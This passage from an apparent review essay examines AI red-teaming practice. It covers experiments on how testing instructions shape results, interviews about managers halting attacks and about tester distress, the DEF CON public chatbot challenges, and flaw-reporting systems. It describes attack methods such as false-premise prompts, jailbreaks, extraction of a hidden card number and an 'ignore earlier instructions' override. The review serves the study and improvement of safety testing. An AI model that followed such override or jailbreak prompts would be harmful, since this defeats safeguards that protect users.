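| | Category plus a specific example | 17.3% |
| Length | Short | 18.0% |
| | Medium | 14.9% |
| | Long | 19.2% |
| Examples | Included | 21.7% |
| | Absent | 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | Included | 15.1% |
| | Absent | 18.7% |

The researchers assigned the area of risk and the level of detail, so the evidence on both is experimental, but the results for detail are hard to interpret because the subject changed along with it. For autonomy, the broad instructions covered loss of control over one's decisions, the narrower ones covered misuse of intellectual property, and the most detailed added a request for a long passage from the novel *Snow Crash*. The success rate fell from 19.2% to 18.9% and then to 15.3%. For psychological harm,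 it fell from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rose to 22.7%. The models may have resisted attacks on some of these subjects better than others, regardless of the level of detail.

The findings on examples and definitions are weaker still. The researchers did not assign either property, and whether a set of instructions had examples or definitions depended entirely on which of the five original texts it came from. Two texts contained examples, two contained definitions, and one of these contained both. Anything else that set those texts apart could explain the difference. Length varied somewhat more because the rewriting changed it, but the researchers did not assign it either. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge the problem.

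They also repeated the experiment with a more capable proprietary model rewriting the instructions and writing the attacks. The evidence for an effect of examples became borderline, and the effect of definitions was no longer distinguishable from chance. Both effects became highly significant when the researchers stopped adjusting for other differences between the five texts. They dropped the adjustment for a technical reason, that neither property ever varies within a text, but this is also why the adjustment is needed. An organiser shouldn't delete the definitions of harm from a test plan because of this result, particularly since annotators need them.

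The experiment had no human testers, and the main version used one attacker model and one judge model. Some of the instructions did not suit their new purpose well. A set about self-harm still contained a cybersecurity exercise's permission to restart machines. Some of the attacker's first prompts had little to do with any harm, including a request to explain climate change and another for a coffee shop logo. A human tester would probably have asked the organiser what the instructions meant. In the simulation, a confused attacker and a well-defended target both lower the success rate, and a reader cannot separate the two from the rate alone.

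### Whether coverage is designed or discovered

Feffer and colleagues conclude that coverage is largely chosen by design rather than discovered. As part of their argument, they estimate that a typical change in the area of risk multiplies the odds of success (successes divided by failures) by about 1.24, while a typical change of target model multiplies them by about 1.31. The first change would raise a 17% success rate to about 20%, and the second would raise it to about 21%. They infer that choosing what to look for matters nearly as much as choosing which model to test.

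The similarity of the two figures depends heavily on the five models tested, all of which had openly available weights. When the researchers added a proprietary frontier model, which was much harder to attack, the typical change between target models rose from a factor of 1.31 to about 5.7. The figure for risk is based on only three areas, and it reflects both the written instructions and how well the models resist each kind of harm.

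What testers chose to attack is better evidence for this claim than their success rate, because an exercise could succeed in 20% of its attacks whether it tested two harms or 200. A quarter of the STAR sample fell into the gender and race bias cluster because the instructions had sent testers there.

Open-ended instructions can also steer people. Requests for help with malicious acts formed the largest cluster in Anthropic's sample, and Weidinger and colleagues note that the instructions had not made such acts a main target. But the few sample topics in those instructions included asking for help with something illegal, such as robbing a bank. Testers might have thought of crime anyway, so the example may not have caused the pattern, but the exercise is still poor evidence of what people attack when nobody guides them.

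Of the conversations that ordinary users flagged, 30% concerned advice and recommendations, a subject that barely appears in either red-team sample. Another 13% concerned images and software, and STAR's testers could not upload files. Neither exercise could have found many failures in these areas, however skilled its testers were.

Testers still make discoveries within the boundaries that designers set. When STAR's testers attacked their own demographic group, the model broke some rule in 41% of conversations but broke the assigned rule in only 26%. When testers attacked other groups, the figures were 35% and 29%. The instructions had therefore not asked for many of these failures, but testers could record them because the form had a place for them. The result about women of colour was also a discovery, although it depended on the designers' decision to cross race with gender.

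Feffer and colleagues are right that designers determine which areas an exercise covers, but the claim goes too far if it suggests that designers also determine what testers find there. When an exercise reports no failures in an area, the first thing to check is whether anyone had instructions to test it. If nobody did, whoever wrote the instructions is responsible for the gap.

### Publishing the instructions

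Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. Some came with full instructions, some organisers withheld theirs to prevent misuse, and some reports mentioned red-teaming without describing the instructions. Feffer and colleagues argue that a success rate cannot be interpreted without knowing the instructions used, and that rates from exercises with different instructions are not comparable.

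"Uninterpretable" is a little strong, since even an unexplained failure proves that the failure is possible. The argument is more convincing when someone uses the rate to rank models or reassure the public. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of what outsiders can learn from the details but not from the success rate alone. They examined 160 supposedly harmful requests that another research team had made public. That team had reported success rates above 80% for political requests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and had presented this as a failure to enforce OpenAI's policy. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying with one of the ten political requests would clearly break the policy, complying with two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline.

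Organisers have good reasons to withhold some instructions, such as those that name a particular poison or describe a working attack. Feffer and colleagues suggest that organisers who cannot publish the exact wording should describe it along the thirteen dimensions. In their own release, they published the five original texts but will share the full set of attacks and responses only with researchers and safety teams who ask for it. For STAR, Google DeepMind published an example of the instructions and the general areas of its safety policy, but not the full list of rules.

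Outsiders could learn from a description along thirteen dimensions that an exercise had defined harm, but they would still need the definition to judge whether it was sensible. The organiser could safely publish that definition for most social harms. Internally, the company has little excuse not to keep the exact instructions with every transcript, especially for a method like STAR, where each conversation has its own instructions. Without them, nobody can later tell whether a tester ignored a harm or was never assigned it.

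### Leaving experts room to explore

Detailed instructions give crowdworkers a clear task and stop a large group from repeating the same easy attack. But Weidinger and colleagues warn that specialists may find it harder to use their expertise within fixed parameters, and suggest offering the parameters as starting points instead. A chemist who notices something strange in a model's answer should be free to follow it up, even if the assignment was about something else.

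The choice also depends on the purpose of the exercise. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish red-teaming that measures how often something happens from red-teaming that aims to show it can happen at all. Measurement requires assignments that other people can repeat. A search for unknown problems needs only one convincing example, and a fixed list of harms can hinder it.

Software companies have faced a similar choice between scripted tests and free exploration. *Exploratory Testing* (2017) drew on focus groups at four companies in Sweden. Participants rated freer testing better for uncovering unknown defects, and scripted testing better for making defects easy to reproduce. These ratings are opinions, and the companies had picked participants partly for their interest in exploratory testing. According to *A Decision Support Method for Recommending Degrees of Exploration in Exploratory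 Testing* (2017), free testing finds significant faults when testers have a lot of experience and know how the system should behave, conditions that many crowdworkers would not meet.

An organiser can use both approaches in turn. Experts explore first, and a coordinator then labels their transcripts with the structured exercise's parameters to find gaps in the experts' coverage. When an expert finds a new kind of failure, the coordinator can assign it to a larger group to measure how often it occurs. The organiser has to keep some of the experts' time unassigned, even as the number of parameter combinations grows.

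## What 17 practitioners in China said about red-team work

In Anthropic's 2022 exercise and STAR, the researchers could largely choose their own methods. Testers in ordinary companies also have to deal with managers, clients and launch dates. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) examines how this affects the work through interviews with 17 people in China who test generative AI or work closely with people who do.

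The researchers found participants through LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, then asked the first ones to suggest others. Five were in-house testers, three were engineers who also did testing, and one was a product manager. Two did outsourced testing for other companies, five were university researchers, and one was an outside expert on risk who had tested a government chatbot. The researchers used the first two interviews to refine their questions. The other 15 lasted 46 minutes on average, and several of the study's counts cover only those 15 people.

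The 17 interviews can show how something happens, but they are too few to establish how common it is. The participants' average age was 26, only two were women, and more than half had been testing for less than a year. Recruitment by referral may also have brought in colleagues who described the same events. The study gives only the testers' side of their disputes with managers and clients.

### How the work was divided

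One participant tested a system that writes comments under users' posts on a large social media platform. Four testers split a list of keywords, and their meetings covered only the words on the list. The outside expert worked from a similar list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor the internet. He wrote prompts to see whether the government's chatbot would repeat any of the terms.

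A word list is easy to divide among testers, and a manager can see which parts are finished. But a comment can be cruel or misleading without containing any listed word, and if each tester is assigned only part of the list, nobody is responsible for finding harms outside it.

At other companies, the same people attacked the system and worked on the fixes. An engineer who tested a virtual try-on app for clothes and make-up said her team divided up the app each day, attacked their parts, and then identified where and how to fix the problems. This avoids a handover, but people who know the defences tend to try attacks that the defences already cover. One university researcher said that testers who know how developers trained a model look for faults along the same lines and become less creative. Testers who have to fix what they find may also be slower to report faults they can't fix.

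Outsourced testers are further from the developers, but they often have to negotiate their test plans with the client. A client can exclude an awkward part of the system from testing, and a firm that wants another contract has little reason to object. The final report may then describe every test accurately but omit the main risk. Readers can spot the omission only if the report records both what the firm proposed to test and what the client accepted.

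Few participants used research on ordinary users to decide what to look for. When asked whom they were protecting, they named groups as different as teenagers, people who easily believe misinformation, and customers of their own shopping platform. Consulting specialists did not always make up for this lack of research. Psychologists helped one company develop a therapy chatbot, but people used to chatting with an AI grew impatient with standard clinical questionnaires, and some found them upsetting. The company had to shorten the questionnaires.

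### Orders to let the defenders win

Ren and colleagues name resistance, inertia and "mediocracy" as three obstacles to effective testing. Resistance means that an organisation refuses or delays the changes a finding requires. They trace it partly to late testing. Eleven participants described testing that started only after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release. By then, correcting a basic design fault is expensive and may delay the launch.

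The most serious example came from an outsourced tester who worked on weather prediction software. His team first got the system to produce fake disaster reports with entertaining touches, which the leaders thought might be useful for social media promotion. The team then broke into the underlying system and paused the sensors that fed it data. According to the tester, the defending "blue team" had no way to fix the weakness. The leaders eventually ordered the attacks to stop, angrily, and various leaders later hinted that the team could not go on testing this way. The tester said the leaders wanted the blue team to win.

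There can be good reasons to halt an attack. If the sensors were in public use, pausing them might have been dangerous, though it is unclear from the published account whether they were. Halting an attack because you want the defenders to win puts the result of the exercise ahead of its purpose. It is also unclear who was responsible for the order, because Ren and colleagues describe angry leaders in one passage and angry clients in another. The difference matters because a client may be entitled to accept a risk to its own product, while a testing firm's managers have no such authority.

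The other outsourced tester told a similar story. On the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. He also described a government project in which six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers on the defending side. Both men mentioned weather warnings, so they may have been describing the same project. Without further evidence, their accounts should not be counted as two independent cases.

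An exercise that is stopped early will usually produce fewer findings, which a later reader could mistake for a sign of safety. The record should therefore include who ordered the stop, why, and which attacks were not tried. Testers also need someone to report to who doesn't answer to the head of the product. Ren and colleagues recommend testing throughout development, when changes are cheaper. That would probably reduce resistance, but a serious fault found in the final version would still threaten the launch.

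### Looking in the wrong places and fixing the minimum

Ren and colleagues use "inertia" to describe an exercise that finds little because its organisers have discouraged a thorough search. Its causes include familiarity with the defences and an excessive demand for novelty. The outside expert said that a manager told the team to use their imaginations, because engineers would already have fixed any attack described online. This may be a sensible use of an expert's time, but somebody still has to check that the old attacks no longer work, because a fix can fail and a later change to the model can undo it.

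The evidence for inertia is weaker than that for resistance. It comes mainly from a researcher's general comment about in-house testers and one expert's experience of one project. Neither shows that inertia caused a team to miss a particular harm.

The researchers use "mediocracy" (sometimes "mediocrity") to mean doing just enough to avoid punishment. For example, a tester at an online shopping company said that safety violations were common in the industry and that regulators were unlikely to single her company out, so it put shareholders first. It was content to be the second least compliant company, but did not want to be the least. She also said that companies trying to catch up with the market leaders had less computing power to spare for security.

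The keyword lists fit this pattern, since a company can satisfy a regulator by blocking the listed terms without addressing other harms. But not every participant described a company that did the minimum. The developer of the therapy chatbot arranged for counsellors to follow up with test users who showed signs of distress, and a team member called this a duty.

### Who got the most distressing work

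The shopping company's tester also described how women came to do all her team's work on AI-generated pornography. Most of the testers were men when she joined. Some men said the material was affecting them, including their sex lives, and managers moved them to other work or they left. Managers thought women were more stable and less likely to quit, and began sending new female testers to the team. A male participant, discussing women's role in this work, suggested that women in Western countries, where the technology came from, were more comfortable with sexual content.

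The sample included only two women, so the study can't establish how widespread this practice is. But the account shows how it can develop without a formal policy. Each time a manager excuses someone who complains, the work passes to people who haven't complained or who feel less able to. Interns and recent graduates are in a weak position to refuse, and one participant's entire red team was four part-time interns.

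Most of the companies provided no formal psychological support. The outsourced tester on the weather project said his company gave some guidance in meetings but left staff responsible for their own mental health. Some testers relied on colleagues for comfort, and one felt he was adding to his colleagues' distress.

Outsourcing can shift the harm to people who are even less visible. The shopping company's tester said that companies had hired large outside teams to label harmful material because there was too much for their own staff to review. In the essay *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, four Microsoft researchers warn that outsourced workers tend to have less job security and fewer protections (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024). Employees are more secure, but may be unable to refuse an assignment or to speak publicly about it.

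### What testing does to testers

*AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger survey of 67 people who moderate, label or test digital content, along with 22 interviews, all conducted between June and August 2023. Only nine of those surveyed did red-teaming. They spent a median of 15 hours a week with the material, while 61% of the whole group spent 30 to 40 hours. Across the group, people with more weekly exposure tended to report worse sleep (a correlation of 0.36), as did those who worked longer without a break (0.43). Average sleep was still between "fair" and "good", and nightmares were rare.

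Testing may be no easier than moderation, despite the shorter hours, because testers have to produce the harmful material themselves. One tester read white supremacist blogs to learn how their writers talk, then discussed what they had learned with the team. Zhang and colleagues found that the better people were at making a model misbehave, the worse they could feel about themselves. They describe this as a kind of moral injury, meaning distress at having acted against one's own values. Another tester found prepared prompts reassuring because somebody else had thought them up. Such prompts may therefore protect testers, but they leave less room for discovery.

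*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* provides a more direct measurement. Its 20 participants had studied at regional universities in South Korea, whose graduates are stereotyped as less able than graduates from Seoul. The participants tried to make chatbots express this stereotype, and judged 52 of their 82 attacks successful. Their distress rose sharply, with an average increase 1.08 times the standard deviation of the individual changes. Negative emotions rose almost as much. Self-esteem did not change significantly, but participants' regard for their own group fell. Five people had reactions that worried the researchers, such as shame or a pounding heart.

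The study had no comparison group, so some of the change may have come from spending 45 minutes thinking about discrimination. The researchers measured people immediately afterwards, so the study can't show how long the effects lasted. But they had excluded seven applicants with signs of trauma, so unscreened testers might have fared worse. Many participants valued the work, and 14 of the 20 wanted more time. However, one person felt ashamed of having repeatedly asked a machine to call people like him inferior, even though all his attacks had failed.

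These results are another reason to have members of a targeted group annotate transcripts and leave the attacks to other people. Reviewing a limited number of transcripts would reduce group members' exposure, but the exercise would lose attacks based on their experience.

### Support as part of staffing

Therapy is the most obvious support to offer, but many people don't use it. All 67 people in Zhang and colleagues' survey had access to professional help, and 48 had used it, including five of the nine testers. Gillespie and colleagues warn that low use doesn't prove workers don't need help, since they may fear for their jobs or be unable to spare the time. They add that companies have a reason not to investigate too closely, because evidence of harm could make them legally liable.

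*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) collects ideas from other jobs that involve violence or distress. Actors use routines to step out of a role, and testers could similarly use separate accounts for attacks and end each session with a discussion. Managers could vary assignments, pay experienced testers to support newer ones, and tell people which safety improvements their findings led to. Research on content moderators gives some support for peer contact. Moderators who talked to colleagues were less distressed, while using mental health services made no clear difference, possibly because the people who sought help were more distressed to begin with. Nobody has shown that these measures together work for red teamers.

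Some of these measures are possible only with enough staff. Suppose four testers equally share 60 hours a week of the most disturbing work. If two opt out and the company hires nobody, the other two will each go from 15 hours to 30. The right to refuse then protects some testers by giving others more of the work, much as it did on the shopping company's team. A manager who records each person's hours of exposure can see this happening, provided that the company uses the figures to share out work and not to judge who is tough enough for it.

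Automation may not solve the problem, because, as *Locating Risk* (2025) argues, people are left with more of the complex and sensitive material when software takes over routine labelling. They might work fewer hours in total but find each hour worse. Especially little is known about short-term workers, as *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) points out, because research on support has concentrated on full-time moderators with more formal contracts.

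### How far the findings apply elsewhere

A 2026 interview study by Alvarado Garcia, Wan and their co-authors offers a partial check on the Chinese study. They interviewed 22 people who make or use red-teaming datasets. Fifteen were PhD students, and only three of the 16 industry practitioners they invited agreed to take part. But ten of the 17 people in the Chinese study worked at technology companies, so each study covers some of what the other misses.

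The two studies agree most closely that red-teaming neglects users. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that their participants often did not specify who was at risk, and none had worked on red-teaming with experts outside computer science. Nineteen of the 22 tested only single requests, although some harms emerge over a long conversation. Researchers who reused a dataset tended to inherit its definitions of harm. This can narrow testing much as a government keyword list does, so regulation is not the only cause.

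The 2026 interviews did not cover pressure from managers or testers' wellbeing, so they neither confirm nor contradict the accounts of halted attacks and distressing work. Other evidence suggests that weak support is not peculiar to China, though it does not show that managers elsewhere tell testers to lose. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on a broader range of safety and ethics work, found that nearly all the papers mentioned a lack of organisational support. Startups fared worse than large companies, but there were signs of improvement as companies created dedicated roles. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) likewise describes red-teaming in industry as competing for time within release schedules.

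The studies differ most on automation. Eleven of the 15 people in the main Chinese interviews had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on them, because they found the tools inaccurate or poorly suited to their work. Many of the dataset researchers used automated judges because they had too much material to read. One had run a competition that produced more than two million conversations. The size of the task probably explains some of this difference, since a team with a few hundred responses can read them all. The tools have also changed quickly, so the Chinese interviews are a poor guide to how much testers use automation now.

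## Public testing at DEF CON and the handling of flaw reports

Testers at a public event have no manager who can order them to let the defenders win. DEF CON, an annual hacker conference in Las Vegas, has hosted two large public tests of language models. In August 2023, visitors had 50 minutes to try to get bad answers from a chatbot. A year later, they had to show that a model failed systematically and convince its developer to change the model's documentation.

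AI Village, Humane Intelligence and SeedAI organised the 2023 event. AI Village organised a second in 2024 with the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit that publishes its models openly. The main figures come from the organisers' slides for the 2023 event, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, and from *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), a paper by people who judged the second event.

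| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | 2,244 | 495 |
| Target | Eight anonymised models | One model, OLMo, with a safety filter |
| Task | 21 set challenges | Find behaviour that contradicts the model's documentation |
| Time | 50-minute sessions over two and a half days | Two days |
| Submissions | 6,384 conversations | 200 written reports |
| Accepted | 2,702 | Not stated |
| Rewards | Three graphics cards worth $4,500 each | $7,400 in bounties |

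### Fifty minutes with a chatbot

The organisers' press release on Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, lists models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. Microsoft also took part, and Scale AI built the testing platform. Crouse (2023) reported in *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities* that testers worked on secured laptops and got a model at random. They could not see which company had made it.

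In each challenge, testers tried to produce one kind of failure, such as a wrong sum, an invented mountain range or the disclosure of a hidden credit card number. When they thought they had succeeded, they submitted the conversation for grading, and accepted submissions earned points on a leaderboard. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* gives an example from the organisers' final report, in which a tester asked what it meant for the world economy that Qatar was the biggest iron producer. The chatbot wrote about Qatar's large reserves of high-quality ore, although the country is not a significant producer. A typical record from the 2023 event was, like this one, a single conversation containing one mistake.

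False premises like this one worked better than well-known tricks. Telling a chatbot to ignore its earlier instructions failed in all 580 attempts. Judges accepted 76% of reported arithmetic errors, but only 20% of reports that a chatbot had excused human rights violations.

*Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reported that seven judges did the grading, an average of at least about 900 submissions each. The points system allowed only a yes or a no, but some cases needed longer thought. One challenge was to make a model rate some people as less valuable than others, and a tester got a chatbot to rate doctors above other professions. CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* reported that the judges disagreed. Some thought the chatbot had only praised the profession's value to society. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, who helped with the judging, thought it had ranked people,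 because who gets to be a doctor is not random.

Even the overall acceptance rate is uncertain. Judges accepted 2,702 of 6,384 submissions (42%), but the slides give a rate of 45.39%. The slides include no explanation for the difference, though the numbers would agree if about 430 submissions had never been graded. ITPro Today mistook 2,702 for the total number of submissions. Testers submitted only the conversations they thought had worked, so neither percentage is an attack success rate. About 15% of all 17,469 conversations led to an accepted submission.

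### What the companies let the organisers publish

The organisers released headline figures on 29 August 2023, about two weeks after the event. Their full transparency report followed in April 2024, and *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (2024) covered it that month. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces parts of the report, including a passage on future research that directs readers to a "semi-public" dataset of the conversations. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, cites a version dated June 2024.

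The published conversations do not identify the developer. CyberScoop reported that the companies had joined only after the White House became involved, and that comparisons between their models would probably be off limits. Sven Cattell, the founder of AI Village, said the agreements were more constraining than he would have liked. Employees of two of the companies, Cohere and Google, co-wrote the report, and all the participating companies could review it before publication. The authors say they did their analysis independently.

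The success rates are hard to interpret without the names, because some companies had supplied research models with little safety training and others complete products with extra filters. An acceptance rate of 45% for legal misinformation could mean that all eight were mediocre or that a few were terrible. The report could describe how chatbots fail in general, but it published no findings that a particular developer had to answer.

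### From one bad answer to a systematic flaw

AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* explained that testers at the 2024 event would need more than a single failure. They would have to collect enough examples to show a tendency, because no language model is right every time and a developer can dismiss any one failure as a fluke.

Suppose a developer claims in a model's documentation that the model refuses 95% of a certain kind of harmful request. If the claim is true, a tester who sends 20 such requests has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one bad answer. Five or more bad answers would occur only about 0.3% of the time, so they would be good evidence against the claim.

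This works only if the 20 requests are a fair sample. A tester who sent 400 requests would expect about 20 failures from a model that met the claim, and could submit just those. According to AI Village, the 2024 rules therefore asked testers how they had sampled and processed their data and how much they had collected. The event's software also stored every prompt and response. In spot checks, the judges found several reports whose arguments did not match the data.

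Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), won the prize for the best single submission. In CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, he describes asking OLMo to summarise laws that he had made up. One was a Nevada bill on "AI sanitation", and OLMo supplied a bill number and described its contents. His first report contained eight prompts and statistics on how often each one worked. The judges asked for 20 different prompts, so he wrote 12 more.

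OLMo tended to accept false premises, a weakness much like the one in the Qatar example. But Shea-Blymyer's report covered a whole kind of use, and others could check it by rerunning all 20 prompts. Ai2 responded by adding a warning to OLMo's documentation that the model might accidentally give professional advice and was no replacement for a qualified person.

### Who decided what OLMo was meant to do

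At the event, a flaw meant unexpected behaviour outside the model's intended purpose and scope, so testers could show that OLMo had a flaw only if there was a written statement of its purpose. The organisers prepared a new model card, a document describing what a model is for and how well it performs, and deliberately made its claims too ambitious. OLMo was supposed to support all common uses of a language model, while WildGuard, Ai2's moderation tool, blocked harmful ones.

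A good report had to describe an important problem, support it with evidence and show that the behaviour contradicted the model card. Staff from Ai2 and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes, made the first decision on each report. AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants* describes them as playing the role of a company deciding what to do about a reported flaw. If a tester disputed the decision, independent experts were available to mediate. Volunteers helped testers improve their reports and discuss them with the panel.

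This arrangement let a developer judge complaints about its own model. Stored transcripts and outside mediators provided some protection against unfair decisions, and Ai2 had little to lose from an unflattering report on a research model. A company close to a launch might judge reports less generously. Outsiders could examine the evidence soon afterwards. Dreadnode, which supplied the testing interface, lists a public dataset from the event with about 121,000 entries, last updated on 20 September 2024.

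The panel began with quick checks and gave a report a full review only if it passed them. It returned most reports to the tester at the first stage, usually because they showed one instance of a known problem. Many testers were new to this kind of work. In *GRT2 Review*, Farley recalls going to the panel's table to ask what a model card was. He then added nine examples to a report, along with the percentage of wrong answers and the part of the model card he was contesting. By the end of the day he had submitted six reports, and the panel had already rewarded four.

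Several disputes depended on what OLMo's developers had intended. The model card's broad claims could be read as endorsing legal advice, although another Ai2 document, which testers had not seen, ruled it out. The panel settled the matter by adding this exclusion to the model card. McGregor and colleagues think this substantially reduces the risk to responsible users. That may be optimistic, since the change did not make OLMo less likely to invent a law and does not protect users who never read the model card.

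Other cases depended on the user, because a request might be harmless from one person and dangerous from another, or on the country, because some material is illegal only in some places. The panel consulted specialists, including legal experts, but could not cover everything. Shea-Blymyer recalls that on the second day it began requiring reports in English, because it had struggled to grade reports in Japanese and Korean. The rule excluded failures that occur only in other languages.

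While reading reports, the panel also discovered a fault in its own set-up. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system asked OLMo again with an instruction to refuse, instead of blocking the answer. This made attacks easier, and many reports reflected the fault directly or indirectly. Testers did not know the system worked this way. A flaw report therefore has to record how the developer configured the whole system, or an engineer may spend weeks retraining a model when the fault is in the software around it.

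McGregor and colleagues do not give the number of accepted reports. They say $7,400 of a $10,000 pool was paid out, but DEF CON Franklin's *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack* gives a total of $7,850, shared by 48 people. If each person had a separate report, the panel must have accepted at least 48.

### How rewards steered the testers

After half a day of judging, the organisers raised the bounty tenfold, to $500, for a report that justified changing the model card. According to AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes*, they also began paying $50 for a single prompt that produced a valid violation. The $50 bounty kept beginners interested, but it also encouraged them to produce jailbreaks in bulk. Jailbreaks are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safeguards. By the end of the first day, the panel had stopped paying $50 for them.

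The panel's refusal to accept single prompts frustrated one security engineer, as did the later loss of the $50 payments for jailbreaks. After several conversations with the panel, he began to demonstrate broader failures in the model. He earned $2,350, roughly 30% of all the money paid, including a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments and the later, higher standard. They recommend keeping a small reward for single examples, with limits on how many a tester can claim.

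Points may also have influenced which challenges testers chose in 2023. The challenge to extract a hidden credit card number attracted 2,350 conversations, compared with 275 for misinformation about citizens' rights and 191 for "overcorrection", in which a model treats a majority group differently to avoid offending a minority. A card number is an appealing target because a tester knows at once whether it is right. But the challenges also differed in difficulty, so the counts don't prove that easy scoring caused the imbalance.

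In September 2025, the bug bounty company HackerOne and the training platform Hack The Box ran a ten-day, automatically scored competition with 11 challenges. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that 217 of the 504 people who registered took an active part. About 98% of them solved the introductory challenge, but only about 34% solved the last one, which had several layers of defence.

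The DEF CON event was a capture-the-flag contest, a format in which software usually checks whether a tester has found the right answer. Hundreds of people can then get a verdict immediately, without human judges. But the software can reward only failures that the designers thought of. A tester who was looking for a secret password and noticed the model inventing a law would normally score nothing for it, and so would have an incentive to move on.

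The average success rate was about 82.5% on challenges that involved manipulating the model's output and 74.6% on those that involved extracting data. Bozdemir and colleagues conclude that manipulating output is easier. But with only 11 challenges, the challenge designers could have produced the same gap by making the extraction tasks a little harder.

Instant verdicts also encourage testers to keep trying. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) analyses challenges on Crucible, the platform that Dreadnode supplied for DEF CON in 2024. Of individual attempts, 1.97% succeeded, but testers eventually solved 48.79% of the challenges they took on.

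Larger crowds of testers do not necessarily produce more useful records. When AI Village announced its 2025 event, it admitted that its earlier exercises had produced findings in formats that were difficult for developers to use at scale. It decided to use that year's event to improve the evaluations themselves.

### Standard reports, legal protection and shared disclosure

At DEF CON, testers had permission to attack and could talk to the developer in person. Someone who finds a flaw at home may not know whom to tell or whether reporting it is safe. In 2025, Shayne Longpre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his co-authors proposed standard flaw reports, legal protection for people who test in good faith, and a shared system for disclosing flaws to everyone affected.

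The ideas behind public testing and flaw reporting come from computer security. Singh and colleagues write that companies used to threaten hackers who found weaknesses, until bug bounties became standard practice in the early 2010s. Security researchers now often tell the affected companies privately and allow time for a fix before publishing, a practice called coordinated disclosure. For AI, the same attack may work on several companies' models, so telling only one developer can leave the others exposed.

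Legal protection for testers, often called a safe harbour, is usually a promise not to sue or ban those who follow agreed rules. Testers need it because they may have to break a product's terms of use to show that its safeguards fail. McGregor and colleagues want policies to protect independent testers even where a developer has no reporting programme. Otherwise, developers could decide which outsiders may test their models by not setting up a programme.

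In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) turned the ideas about reporting into a working form after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. The form begins with three questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which questions follow. Reports involving abuse material stop at this point, and the tester gets advice on contacting the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime.

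For other flaws, the form requires only six fields, but a tester can fill in up to 30. The software then produces a report that other programs can read. Testers can keep the report to themselves or send it to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and public databases. By default, the system stores nothing centrally, which reduces the risk of someone stealing a collection of unfixed flaws. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had found, and their complaints led to changes in the form. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

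### Reasons developers hold back

Workload is a serious objection. McGregor and colleagues compare judging each report to a small peer review, and their panel had only 200 reports. A popular chatbot could attract far more, many of them duplicates or poorly supported. Bugcrowd, the bounty company that handled the 2024 reports, lets its clients filter submissions by a tester's record. This saves time but makes it harder for newcomers, like the one who won $2,350 at DEF CON, to have their reports considered.

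Developers also want more detail than testers like to provide. They told Longpre and colleagues that engineers need to know the model's version, how the tester accessed it and where the tester was, since laws vary by place. Most existing forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box. The six compulsory fields are a compromise, and developers will still have to ask some testers follow-up questions.

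A published report can guide attackers before the developer has fixed the flaw, and some flaws may never be completely fixed. For these, *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) suggests allowing more time before disclosure. It also suggests recording the general weakness separately from each specific attack that exploits it, so that blocking one attack does not make the weakness look solved.

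Sinha and colleagues, most of whom work at Carnegie Mellon University, also disagree with proposals for separate AI disclosure centres. They would rather extend the existing security system, because attackers do not care whether a weakness is in a model or in ordinary software, and because this would avoid building new institutions. But security programmes can be a poor fit for social harms. Google's bounty programme for AI flaws, for example, sends reports of harmful content to separate channels. A tester who found that a chatbot insulted one ethnic group could struggle to get a security team to treat this as a flaw.

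Commercial rivalry is a harder problem to solve. A developer that warns its competitors about a shared weakness helps them fix their products and may reveal that its own product has the same problem. Small developers may also struggle to pay for the software and staff needed to process standard reports.

### What developers have adopted

By June 2026, when Longpre and colleagues published a survey of 12 reporting channels, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all had ways for outsiders to report flaws. Many AI researchers did not know about them, or could not tell which one to use. One of OpenAI's forms had seven fields, the fewest in the survey, while a form from MITRE, a US research organisation, had the most, at 53. Nine of the 12 channels permitted public disclosure and eight had some arrangement for coordinating with other organisations, but only three accepted anonymous reports.

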